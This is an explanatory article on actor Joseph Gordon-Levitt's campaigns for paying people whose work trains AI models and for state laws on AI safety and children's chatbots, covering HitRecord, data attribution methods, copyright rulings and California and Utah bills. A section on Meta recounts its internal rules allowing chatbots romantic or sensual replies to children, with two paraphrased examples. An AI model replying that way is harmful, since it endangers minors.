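# Joseph Gordon-Levitt on paying people for AI training data and regulating AI companies

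## Who Gordon-Levitt is and where his view of data came from

Joseph Gordon-Levitt (born 1981) is an American actor, writer and director who founded HitRecord, an online community whose members make films, music and books together. He started as a child actor; Digital Trends' *Joseph Gordon-Levitt talks HitRecord’s origins and future* lists *A River Runs Through It* and six seasons of the television comedy *3rd Rock from the Sun* among his early work. As an adult he has acted in films including *Brick*, *Inception* and *Snowden*, and he wrote and directed *Don Jon* (2013). Since 2023, when he published an op-ed on AI and pay in The Washington Post, he has also campaigned for AI companies to pay the people whose work trains their models. He has pressed American lawmakers to regulate those companies, and in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform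 all humans at nearly every intellectual task.

He is also directing a thriller about AI for Netflix, with Rachel McAdams in the lead. He recalls in HITRECORD's *I’m directing a Netflix movie about AI* that he started the script in late 2022, mostly by talking to people from technology companies, universities, government and think tanks. Franklin (2026) reported in *Five More Join Gordon-Levitt's AI Thriller "2034"* that the film was in production by June 2026 under the working title *2034*. Netflix plans to release it in 2027.

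Gordon-Levitt objects to who profits from generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of such material) and to how few rules bind the companies that sell it. Press coverage has often misleadingly cast him as an enemy of the technology, as in the Wall Street Journal interview headline that RightsTech's *Meet Hollywood's AI Doomsayer* (2024) takes as its title. Asked in March 2025 whether he was against AI, he answered "not even a little bit", according to TheWrap's *High Anxiety*, and said that excitement had first drawn him to the subject. Fortune (2025) reported that he would use AI tools himself if companies set them up ethically. At the Web Summit conference in Lisbon in November 2025, he imagined two 15-year-olds in Mumbai using AI to make a bedroom film look as good as *The Avengers*. He says in *Your digital self should belong to you*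 that this sounded great to him, so long as the people whose work went into the tool share in whatever the film earns.

His tone towards the companies has hardened since. In *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*, Dodds (2026) reported that he told guests at a TIME dinner that the law should be closing today's AI companies because of how they operate. A person can hold that view and still like the technology, but the two are somewhat hard to separate in practice because those companies make most of the tools his two teenagers would use.

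### HitRecord and its rule for sharing money

HitRecord began in the mid-2000s as a small community that Gordon-Levitt ran with his brother Dan, a software engineer. In 2010 they relaunched it at the Sundance film festival as a production company. Members posted text, drawings, tunes and video clips, which any other member could download, alter and repost if they credited the person whose work they built on. A poem could become the lyrics to a song, and the song could then be used in an animation that still credited the poem. Members kept ownership of what they posted and could sell it elsewhere, but if they deleted a piece, they could not remove it from existing remixes.

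The June 2018 terms of hitRECord, as the company then spelled its name, set out how it divided the money. The company subtracted costs, including distribution fees, advertising and sums owed under union agreements, from what a finished product had earned. Half of the remaining profit went into a pool for the contributors, and the company kept the other half. A committee appointed by the company, which could consist of one person, then published a proposed percentage of the pool for each contributor. Contributors had at least two weeks to argue for a different split or point out a missing name. The committee then set the final shares at its own discretion, and no one could contest them. Employees took nothing from the pool, and their shares went to the other contributors. The company also published what it paid each person.

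Later versions changed the wording more than the substance. HitRecord's *Terms for Including Contributions for Monetized Final Products* (2021) kept both the comment period and the company's final say. The total was generous, but the company decided how to split it fairly autocratically, which may be unavoidable. The company said in its guidance that it had looked for a formula that would work every time but had not found one, because every project was different.

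Contributors' half of the profit was worth nothing if a production made none, and the company warned in its 2018 terms that many never would. For the television series *HitRecord on TV*, the company therefore set aside $50,000 of each episode's budget for contributors, or $800,000 over sixteen episodes, whether or not the show made a profit. VentureBeat (2019) reported that by June 2019 the company expected to have paid contributors more than $3 million since 2010, including about $375,000 in the latest year. If the company paid out the television money in full, roughly a quarter of that total came from sums it had negotiated in advance, so profit sharing supplied less of the money than the fifty-fifty slogan suggests.

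The amounts per person were also small. HitRecord had 750,000 users in 2019, so the year's payments averaged 50 cents each. Most users presumably had no work in a paid production. Those who did will have earned much more, but few can have made a living from it.

HitRecord also drew a complaint like the one its founder now makes against AI companies. In 2018 it worked with the video game company Ubisoft to let fans contribute material to a game, which some players saw as a way to get cheap labour. Critics called it "spec work", meaning work done without any assurance of pay. Gordon-Levitt denied that the project saved Ubisoft money or cost anyone there a job, as INQUIRER.net's *Whatever happened to HITRECORD platform?* recounts, but HitRecord changed its practice. For more substantial work on paid productions, it would use its own staff or hire a professional or a community member. The parallel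 with AI training is imperfect, since HitRecord's contributors had agreed to the terms and would share any profit. But the dispute suggests that consent and a possible payment later may not satisfy people who think they are doing a job.

Accounts of the company's finances differ. Built In's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt raises $6.4M for artist-collaboration app HitRecord* described it as cash flow positive after it became a production company, while Gordon-Levitt later said that it had run at a loss for a time and that his film earnings had covered the shortfall. In 2019 it took $6.4 million from investors led by Javelin Venture Partners. He told the Lisbon audience that this experience convinced him that government has to set the rules. A company with investors must put its own interests first, he argued, or a competitor will take its place, which would make it useless to appeal to the consciences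 of AI executives.

TheWrap's original report, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt and HitRecord Top Execs Join MasterClass*, says that he and his co-founder Jared Geller became vice-presidents at MasterClass, the online teaching company. Various staff went with them, but the community's site stayed independent and none of its content or data changed hands. TechCrunch's later *Actor and startup founder Joseph Gordon-Levitt worries …* says that he sold HitRecord to MasterClass in 2022, whereas TheWrap describes something closer to a hiring. HitRecord began winding down its collaborative work in May 2022, according to Scholarships360. The name survives on his production company, his online journal and a podcast about AI, *Future Curious*, whose launch Knight (2026) reported in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt launches AI video podcast Future Curious*.

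### What he took from Jaron Lanier

In 2010 Gordon-Levitt was, by his own account, about as optimistic about social media as a person could be. *Who Owns the Future?*, by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and early developer of virtual reality, changed his mind. He read it while playing Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents on American mass surveillance in 2013. In HITRECORD's *Hollywood Reporter* transcript of a conversation at Sundance in 2026, he says he came to the book because a later printing had a new introduction about the Snowden disclosures.

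Lanier's argument starts with how social networks make money. A social network is free to its users and charges advertisers for access to them, so its income rises with the time people spend on the service and with its power to influence what they do there. The company records what each person watches, skips and replies to, and its software uses those records to choose whatever is most likely to keep that person looking. Users supply both the posts that attract other users and the behavioural records that make the advertising valuable, but the company keeps the proceeds. Gordon-Levitt was especially struck by what Lanier had written about the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, two protest movements that had seemed to show social media at its best. Their posts drew great attention but, in Lanier's view, achieved little, because the platforms existed to hold people and show them advertisements.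 According to INQUIRER.net, Gordon-Levitt said that HitRecord, unlike Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok, did not feed its members' posts to machine learning algorithms to make money.

He now applies the analysis to AI companies, whose business he sums up as "Hook you, keep you, serve you ads." This describes some of them better than others. Google and Meta built their fortunes on advertising, but AI companies also sell subscriptions and charge other businesses to use their models, and a company has less reason to sell the attention of customers who pay it directly. Lanier's complaint about unpaid suppliers of data does not depend on advertising. A model trained on a novelist's books has used them whether its owner earns money from advertisers or subscribers. Gordon-Levitt tends to combine the two complaints, although the one about advertising leads to limits on manipulative design and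 Lanier's leads to payment for data.

As a remedy, Lanier proposed in *Who Owns the Future?* that digital networks track where information came from and pay people very small sums when their information is useful to someone else. He and the economist Glen Weyl developed this under the name data dignity, notably in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, a 2018 article in Harvard Business Review. Data dignity is the idea that people should own the data they produce and be paid when it earns money. One person has no bargaining power, since a platform with a billion users loses almost nothing when one leaves, and hardly anyone has time to negotiate over every photograph and search. Lanier and Weyl therefore proposed organisations called mediators of individual data, which would negotiate royalties or wages with technology companies for all their members, much as a trade union does.

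Gordon-Levitt compares the present arrangement to feudalism. He told the Web Summit audience that kings once owned the land and serfs worked it, and that this seemed natural until ordinary people gained the right to own their plots, which made societies richer as well as fairer. He thinks people should likewise own their data, voices and ideas. The comparison captures the imbalance of power well enough, but data is harder to treat as property than land. Two companies can use the same photograph at once, which they cannot do with a field, and a conversation belongs to everyone who took part in it. HitRecord largely avoided this problem because its members posted distinct pieces under their own names.

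### Training data, residuals and the strikes of 2023

Training data is the text, images, sound and other material from which an AI model learns. To train a language model, developers split huge amounts of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each passage, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is. A program compares the result with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent text. The model mostly retains statistical patterns, though models can also reproduce some passages word for word.

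Gordon-Levitt concludes from this that AI products are worth "exactly $0" without data that people produced, as he told TheWrap. At Web Summit he said that models contain no intelligence apart from that of the people behind the data. The first claim is close to the truth for the products he has in mind, but it does not follow that the data accounts for all of their value. The products would also be worth nothing without the chips and the engineering, and he himself has spoken of the companies' "half of the value". The second claim goes too far, because developers now also let models attempt math or programming problems and reinforce the attempts that an automatic check marks as correct. Some of what a model can do therefore comes from practice as well as from human examples.

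His model for payment is the residuals system in his own industry. Actors, writers and directors receive residuals each time a finished work is reused or resold, for instance when a network repeats an episode or a studio licenses an old film to a streaming service. Contracts between the unions and the studios set the amounts. During the 2023 strikes, he suggested on the television programme *Morning Joe* that people should likewise get a share of the money an AI model makes if it has trained on their work, TheWrap reported. One difference is that a chatbot's answer doesn't come with a list of credits, as a repeated episode does.

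The Writers Guild of America had gone on strike in May of that year, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed in July. One dispute was over residuals, which streaming had weakened. The services generally paid writers and actors no more for a hit than for a show few people watched, and the unions wanted residuals tied to audience size. Another dispute was over training data, because studios held decades of scripts and recorded performances. Writers feared that a studio could train a model on their old scripts and then use it to draft new ones, so the Guild asked for a contract forbidding this training. Actors feared that a studio could scan them once and reuse their likeness without asking or paying again.

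## The proposal that AI companies pay for training data

Gordon-Levitt published his op-ed in The Washington Post in July 2023, while both unions were on strike. He asked for far more than either union could have won from the studios. He argued that generative AI can't produce anything until a company has trained it on a large amount of data, which it then recombines, and that the people who made the data deserve residuals. Fox News quoted his example of a program that makes a complete feature film at the click of a button. Its developers would have needed a vast number of earlier films to train it, so he thought the people who made those films should get a substantial part of its earnings. He applied the same argument to doctors, engineers and nearly everyone else who works on a computer. AI might soon threaten their jobs, he argued, and residuals for the data they would have supplied could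 give them some relief.

That week he also told *Morning Joe* that he was worried about the camera operators and sound mixers he works with, TheWrap reported. Residuals in their present form would do little for them directly, because studios pay into Hollywood crews' pension and health plans instead of paying residuals to individual crew members.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that anyone who supplies an essential ingredient is entitled to a continuing share of what the product earns. People do not usually accept this. A farmer who sells wheat to a bakery is paid once and has no claim on the bread. It is also unclear who would collect the money outside the arts. An engineer's drawings generally belong to the employer, and a medical record concerns the patient at least as much as the doctor. Gordon-Levitt asked lawmakers to make residuals mandatory and to change intellectual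 property law so that the payments reached "the people who deserve them", but he did not say who those people were in such cases. He conceded that the plan would need technology that didn't exist yet.

### From consent to payment

He filled in much of the plan in December 2025, when *If AI businesses use your content or data* (Gordon-Levitt, 2025) set four conditions that a company would have to meet before training a model on anyone's material. First, the person would have to opt in, and large platforms could not punish users who refused. Second, people who opted in could restrict what the company did with their work, for instance by ruling out pornography or political advertisements. Third, they would receive a continuing share of the money and could set their own prices, alone or through a guild. Fourth, companies would have to open their records to outside auditors, and agencies like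 ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, would enforce people's rights. Breaking the rules would have to cost a company much more than following them.

For each answer, image or video its AI produces, the company works out how much revenue the output brought in and puts a share into a payment pool. Gordon-Levitt doesn't specify the share but offers YouTube as a benchmark, since it pays creators roughly half of its advertising revenue. The company then ranks the items in its training data by how much each contributed to the output and pays more from the pool for those ranked higher. He rejects an equal split because every payment would be tiny, and because he wants people to earn more for good ideas and hard work.

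Some of these parts are hard to combine. If a fixed share of revenue goes into the pool and a ranking divides it, an individual's own price has no effect on the payment. A company could still leave out data it found too expensive, but it would have to decide before training. The restrictions on use are also hard to apply, because training blends all the data into one set of internal numbers. A company cannot simply exclude one photographer's contribution when a customer asks for a political advertisement. It would have to refuse the request or keep separate models.

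Sharing revenue avoids the weakness of HitRecord's profit sharing, but it moves the risk to the company. If an answer costs 1.2 cents to compute and the customer pays 2 cents, a company that gives away half the revenue loses 0.2 cents on the answer.

Gordon-Levitt insists on continuing payments because he dislikes the deals news organisations have been making. At Web Summit, he described these as mostly one-time buyouts that also forgive "years of past theft". He repeated the point at the CES technology fair in January 2026, according to Rude Vulture's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, and predicted that creators would eventually get recourse for what companies had already taken. His objection draws on his comparison of platform users with serfs. He said in Lisbon that a creator who builds an audience on a platform is building a dream house on rented land. A buyout pays the tenant once without changing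 who owns the land. For a struggling newspaper, however, a guaranteed sum now may be worth more than a share of an uncertain amount under a system that nobody has built.

### Working out who contributed

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot and gets 1,000 answers, so each answer earns the company 2 cents. Half of that, 1 cent, goes into the pool. For one answer, the company's software credits article A with 40% of the pooled cent, article B with 10%, and a million other documents with the remaining half. A's author gets 0.4 cents, B's author gets 0.1 cents, and the other authors get an average of 0.0000005 cents per document. At those rates, A's author would need 250 such answers to earn a dollar, and the author of a typical document among the million would need 200 million answers.

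YouTube can do this step easily because it knows which video an advertisement ran beside. An AI company would have to estimate the 40%. This is called attribution, and the most direct method is to train the model again without article A and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. In the example above, doing this for every document would mean training the model over a million times, and companies train on far more documents than that.

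Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation. If L(z) is the model's error on a training document z, L(q) its error on the answer q, and n the number of documents, then removing z would increase the error on the answer by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each of the model's internal numbers. Each slope is the rate at which the error would change if that number rose slightly. H describes how the slopes of the total training error change as the internal numbers change. Roughly speaking, a document gets a high score if learning from it pushed the internal numbers in the direction that made the answer more likely. For a model with billions of internal numbers, H would have billions of rows and columns, too many to store, so researchers approximate it.

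Both methods treat duplicates unfairly. If two newspapers print the same agency report, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so each would get close to zero even though the answer depended on the report. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the documents one at a time and averaging what each contributes over every possible order. Whichever copy is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. This rule is fairer, but calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation because every possible subset of the documents has to be considered, and thirty documents have more than a billion subsets.

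These methods now need much less computing power, but they are not yet reliable enough to determine payments. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that had most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method was the best at finding influential passages, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact in question. Some influential passages had only strengthened the model's general expectations about names or types of statement. If payment followed influence, a newspaper that broke a story could earn less from it than pages that never mentioned it. This is not obviously wrong, because those pages did help produce the answer. Influence matched factual content more closely in larger models.

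Wang and colleagues, in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), estimated Shapley values during training while adding almost no training time. However, their method requires the outputs it will explain to be specified in advance, and nobody knows a chatbot's future answers while it is still in training. Li and colleagues, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. Gordon-Levitt acknowledged the problem at Sundance in 2026, telling the audience that the technology still "needs to be built", according to HITRECORD's transcript. Companies could reduce the computation by attributing only a random sample of answers and scaling up the payments, but sampling would not correct a method that credited the wrong people.

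Two other schemes largely avoid the problem. In July 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a flat payment in *The AI Dividend*, published on Schneier on Security. Large technology companies would pay a fee for every word their models produced from public data, starting at a tenth of a cent, and the government would divide the money equally among all American residents. In return, the companies would get an automatic licence to train on public data. Schneier and Raghavan considered attribution difficult and invasive, and they expected paying people by the amount they produced to fill the internet with drivel. They estimated the dividend at a couple of hundred dollars per person a year.

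The fee for a 200-word answer would be 20 cents, ten times what the answer in the example earned, so the rate would have to be much lower. The scheme also pays a novelist the same as someone who has never posted anything, and it leaves out the right to refuse, which Gordon-Levitt puts first.

ProRata, which the entrepreneur Bill Gross founded in 2024, splits revenue 50:50 with publishers whose articles its answer engine uses. The engine looks up licensed articles when a user asks a question, and ProRata estimates how much of the answer came from each. This is far easier than tracing an answer back to a model's training data, because the software records which articles it consulted. The method suits news and reference material better than novels or films, which mostly influence how a model writes or draws.

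### Learning, recombining and competing with China

In The Garrison Center's *Almost Everything's Residual, But Not Everyone Is Owed Residuals*, the libertarian commentator Thomas Knapp rejected the idea of residuals for data. He wrote that actors receive residuals because their unions negotiated them, and that nobody owes the inventor of the wheel a penny for each car journey. He argued that Gordon-Levitt must have learned his craft from many teachers, writers and performers, almost none of whom collect anything from *Inception*. Knapp saw no difference between an actor learning this way and a model learning from great writing and performances.

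Gordon-Levitt usually answers that anyone is welcome to remix his work, but he wants a share if they make money from it. This does not really answer the objection, since actors also make money from what they learned. The economic argument in his December 2025 sketch is a better answer. He argues that if companies can absorb any useful work and sell it without paying, the market will eventually stop rewarding people for doing it. An actor who has studied a thousand films becomes one more competitor for parts, whereas a model trained on them can serve millions of customers at once. The teenagers in Mumbai from his Web Summit talk would face the same problem if their film succeeded and an AI company then trained on it. It is uncertain how many people would stop making things, since most HitRecord members contribute without pay, but professionals who need the income would presumably do less.

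This version of the case also holds even though one of his favourite premises fails. He called AI "an algorithmic recombination of human inputs" as recently as September 2026 (Lavin, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*). By then AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, and a model cannot have copied a proof that nobody had written. One could still call a new proof a recombination of known steps, but so are most human proofs, so the word no longer distinguishes AI from human mathematicians.

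The case for payment needs only the weaker claim that human work was a valuable input and that companies used it without permission. But the results in mathematics affect how much companies should pay. If models get more of their ability from practice and computation, the people who wrote the training documents can fairly claim a smaller share, and paying them half of the revenue is harder to justify for a proof than for a summary of this morning's news.

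Other critics have focused on practical consequences. The Lexington Institute's *How Hollywood Threatens U.S. AI Supremacy* called payment for all personal data unworkable and unfair, because the same logic would let people sue their school yearbook's publisher for putting their picture online. Gordon-Levitt's proposal applies only when someone is making money from the data, which excludes some such cases but not a yearbook company that sells copies.

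He told the Web Summit audience that at a private meeting he had heard a prominent figure from Silicon Valley say that American companies had to take creators' work and had no time to arrange payment, or they would lose to China. He agreed that democracies should compete with China but denied that they had to give up fairness to do it, partly because he does not expect a single decisive moment in the race. He could also reply that a charge on revenue need not delay training, because it falls due after a company has trained its model and found customers, whereas asking everyone's permission first would. The objection is therefore much stronger against his demand for consent than against his demand for payment, and Schneier and Raghavan's automatic licence shows that a country can require payment without requiring consent.

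### "Theft" and the law

Gordon-Levitt regularly calls what AI companies have done theft. American law treats it as a question of copyright infringement, which is distinct from theft. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a dealer in bootleg Elvis Presley records had not transported stolen goods. Companies that copied protected work without permission may also have a fair use defence. Judges assess fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. They are more likely to accept a transformative use, meaning one that serves a new purpose.

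Two judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the writers who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Each decision depended on its own facts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not.

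The first appeals court decision on AI training went against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions, and based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit that this was not fair use. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find law, although ROSS pointed out that its customers never saw them. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but copied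 the headnotes because it was easier.

ROSS's software only returned existing passages, and the judges noted that it was not generative AI. Both sides still drew conclusions from the case. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed the reasoning on behalf of copyright owners, while Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, called it a disservice to fair use. A chatbot has many more purposes than a legal search engine, so companies can more easily argue that it is transformative, except perhaps where it replaces the works it was trained on. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that American courts had still not settled the question in November 2026.

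Authors' largest success has come from claims over pirated copies of their books rather than over AI training. The Associated Press reported that in July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement under which Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The first payments were due by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). The settlement is the kind of one-time payment for past use that Gordon-Levitt tells creators not to accept. A book that contributed as much to each answer as article A did in the example would earn 0.4 cents per answer, so it would have to contribute to 750,000 answers to earn $3,000.

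"Theft" therefore best describes the downloading from pirate sites, at least in ordinary speech. Calling all training theft is a moral judgement that the courts have not so far shared. Even if authors won completely, Gordon-Levitt would get only part of what he wants. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, and it covers very little of the data that people produce by clicking, diagnosing or designing, so making companies pay the doctors and engineers he mentions would require a new law.

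Gordon-Levitt has meanwhile backed a narrower measure, the California bill AB 412. It would require AI companies to disclose what they have used for training, as he told his readers in December 2025 under the headline "AI companies are robbing everyone". The bill would not require them to pay, but authors can hardly sue or negotiate over training they do not know about. It would also give auditors some of the records that his own system requires.

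### The Creators Coalition and Tilly Norwood

A week after publishing his sketch of a payment system, Gordon-Levitt helped launch the Creators Coalition on AI. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) reported that the coalition's 18 founders included the director Daniel Kwan and the actress Natasha Lyonne, and that more than 500 people in film and television, from producers to crew members, had signed up. The group asked for consent and payment for training data, protection for jobs, limits on deepfakes and a continuing role for people in creative work.

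The coalition is not a union and cannot call a strike, so its influence depends on whether studios and unions adopt its standards. In its first weeks it mainly recruited supporters and held public discussions. At Sundance in January 2026, Gordon-Levitt described its task as assembling a structure for ethical use. That month he also published a conversation with Kwan, acknowledging in its title that the AI debate was "fracturing the creator community".

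Actors have united more easily over Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character whom the AI studio Particle 6 promotes as an actress. According to Fortune (2025), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected that the software behind her had been trained on countless performers' work without permission or payment, and it opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* has since described her creator's plans to cast her in a film.

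Gordon-Levitt argued in September 2026 that Norwood cannot be an actress, because a performance requires a performer and software is not a person. Lavin reported that he compared her to Donald Duck. Nobody says that Donald Duck gave a performance, and the writers, animators and voice actors who created him receive the credit. The comparison is slightly awkward, since Donald's voice actor does perform, but it helps his larger case. If Norwood is a character, then people made her, including the actors whose recorded work went into the software. Her creator, Eline Van der Velden, defends her as "a new paintbrush", which concedes most of his point because it describes Norwood as a tool rather than a performer. They disagree about whether Norwood's owner owes those actors anything.

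## The campaign for laws on AI safety and children's chatbots

Since 2024, Gordon-Levitt has also campaigned for laws on what AI models do once people use them, beginning with a California bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted to prevent disasters such as a biological attack or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

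In September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers signed an open letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the most expensive models without considering how people used them. On that view, a small model that helps to run a power grid may need closer supervision than a large one that answers customers' complaints.

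Gordon-Levitt and his fellow actor Mark Ruffalo replied in TIME with *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, which blamed lobbyists who had argued that the bill would stifle innovation. They wrote that the chemical industry had used the same kind of argument to defeat laws on PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in non-stick pans and waterproof clothing, which are now in soil, water and human bodies. They compared safety rules for AI to seat belts, which people wear on every journey although few end in a crash.

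Both comparisons support taking precautions before a disaster, but they don't show whether SB 1047 was the right precaution. Researchers can count the deaths that seat belts prevent, but nobody had comparable evidence about safety plans for AI models. Newsom insisted that he did not want to wait for a catastrophe, which Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt dismissed as "doublespeak". They never answered his main objection, about size and use.

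That objection looked weaker a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. The law again singles out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue over $500 million a year. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 requires neither annual outside audits nor a shutdown mechanism. Newsom evidently accepted a size threshold when the duties were lighter, so the burden on companies had probably mattered to him at least as much as the threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers get more from each operation, because a new model below it can match an older one above it.

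### Meta's chatbots and California's two bills on AI companions

In September 2025 The New York Times published an opinion video in which Gordon-Levitt attacked Meta over its chatbots. He relied on Meta's internal rulebook for acceptable chatbot replies, which Reuters had obtained and reported on the month before. The rulebook allowed romantic and sensual conversation with children. Deseret News described two of the examples he read out. In one, a user who mentions being in high school gets a reply about going to bed together. In the other, a user who claims to be eight gets admiring remarks about their body. Gordon-Levitt, who had an eight-year-old, said it was hard to describe how angry this made him.

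Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and deleted them. Later that August it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversation with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. Gordon-Levitt was attacking rules that Meta had already withdrawn. The rules also showed only what Meta allowed, and he acknowledged that the number of children who had had such conversations was unknown. His point about self-regulation still holds, however. Reuters reported that Meta's legal and policy staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, and the company removed the passages only after a reporter asked about them.

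Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded that Gordon-Levitt's wife used to sit on the board of OpenAI, one of Meta's rivals, Fortune reported. She had left the board in November 2023. Gordon-Levitt had disclosed the connection in an early post in his online journal, months before the video, according to Celebitchy's *AI companies are saying 'we don't have to pay you'*. He doesn't seem to treat OpenAI more gently than Meta because of it, since a few weeks later he named OpenAI alongside Meta and Google when he accused the industry of intimidating Newsom. The connection also doesn't affect whether Meta's rules were acceptable, which anyone can judge from their text.

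The accusation about Newsom concerned two bills on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. In October 2025 he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. SB 243 requires companies to make clear that a companion is software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. AB 1064, which was much stricter, would have barred companies from offering a companion to children if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with them.

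Newsom wrote that restrictions this broad might unintentionally ban minors from using such products, when they needed to prepare for a world full of AI. In TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared'*, Gordon-Levitt called SB 243 a "do-nothing bill" and said that Newsom backed away from AB 1064 because he feared the industry's new super PACs, political funds with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend against candidates who might regulate AI. He offered no evidence of this motive beyond the timing.

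"Do-nothing" is an exaggeration, since families can now sue. Gordon-Levitt's complaint about loopholes is stronger, because the rules for minors depend on what the company knows, and a company that doesn't check ages may not know which users are minors. Newsom's worry also had a basis. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a company can make harmful replies rare but can hardly prove that its product is incapable of them. A strict reading of AB 1064 might therefore have kept children off nearly every companion chatbot.

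Whether that counts against the bill depends on how much companions benefit children, and Gordon-Levitt evidently thinks they do very little good. At a Fortune conference in December 2025, he said that contact with other people helps build neural pathways in young brains and that companies were selling children "synthetic intimacy" instead. He drew on conversations with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and compared the software in AI toys to slot machines. Character.AI, a leading companion company, had decided that October to bar under-18s from open-ended chats after several families sued it, so at least one company could accept something close to the ban that Newsom feared.

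### Utah's HB 286 and the attempts to stop state laws

In January 2026, Gordon-Levitt testified to a House committee in Utah, a Republican state, while he was there for the Sundance festival. He supported HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work in sales at Google. In *Child Safety Before Profit*, Gordon-Levitt recounts telling the committee that only one principle guided AI companies, "making money". The committee approved the bill unanimously, although the technology industry complained of vague language, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*.

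HB 286 was much like SB 53 but added provisions on children. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Large developers would have had to publish a public safety plan, and also a child protection plan if minors could be expected to use their chatbot and it had at least a million monthly users. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and set fines of up to $3 million, Deseret News (2026) reported.

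The Utah Legislature's bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defined a catastrophic loss as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage above $1 billion. It defined a child safety risk as a foreseeable risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. The complaint about vagueness has some merit here, because courts decide whether a person was reckless partly by asking what that person knew, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. But the definition mainly determined what a company had to plan for and report, so a cautious company could have reported doubtful cases.

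Fiefia told the House about Adam, a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. According to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), he said the developer had ignored its own safety procedures to launch before a competitor. HB 286 would have required developers to publish their plans and follow them, so this kind of shortcut could have led to a fine.

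HB 286 never got a final vote. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The office gave no explanation beyond a reference to the administration's AI agenda. Days later the House majority leader set the bill aside. Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety campaigner, told Axios that the memo had doomed it.

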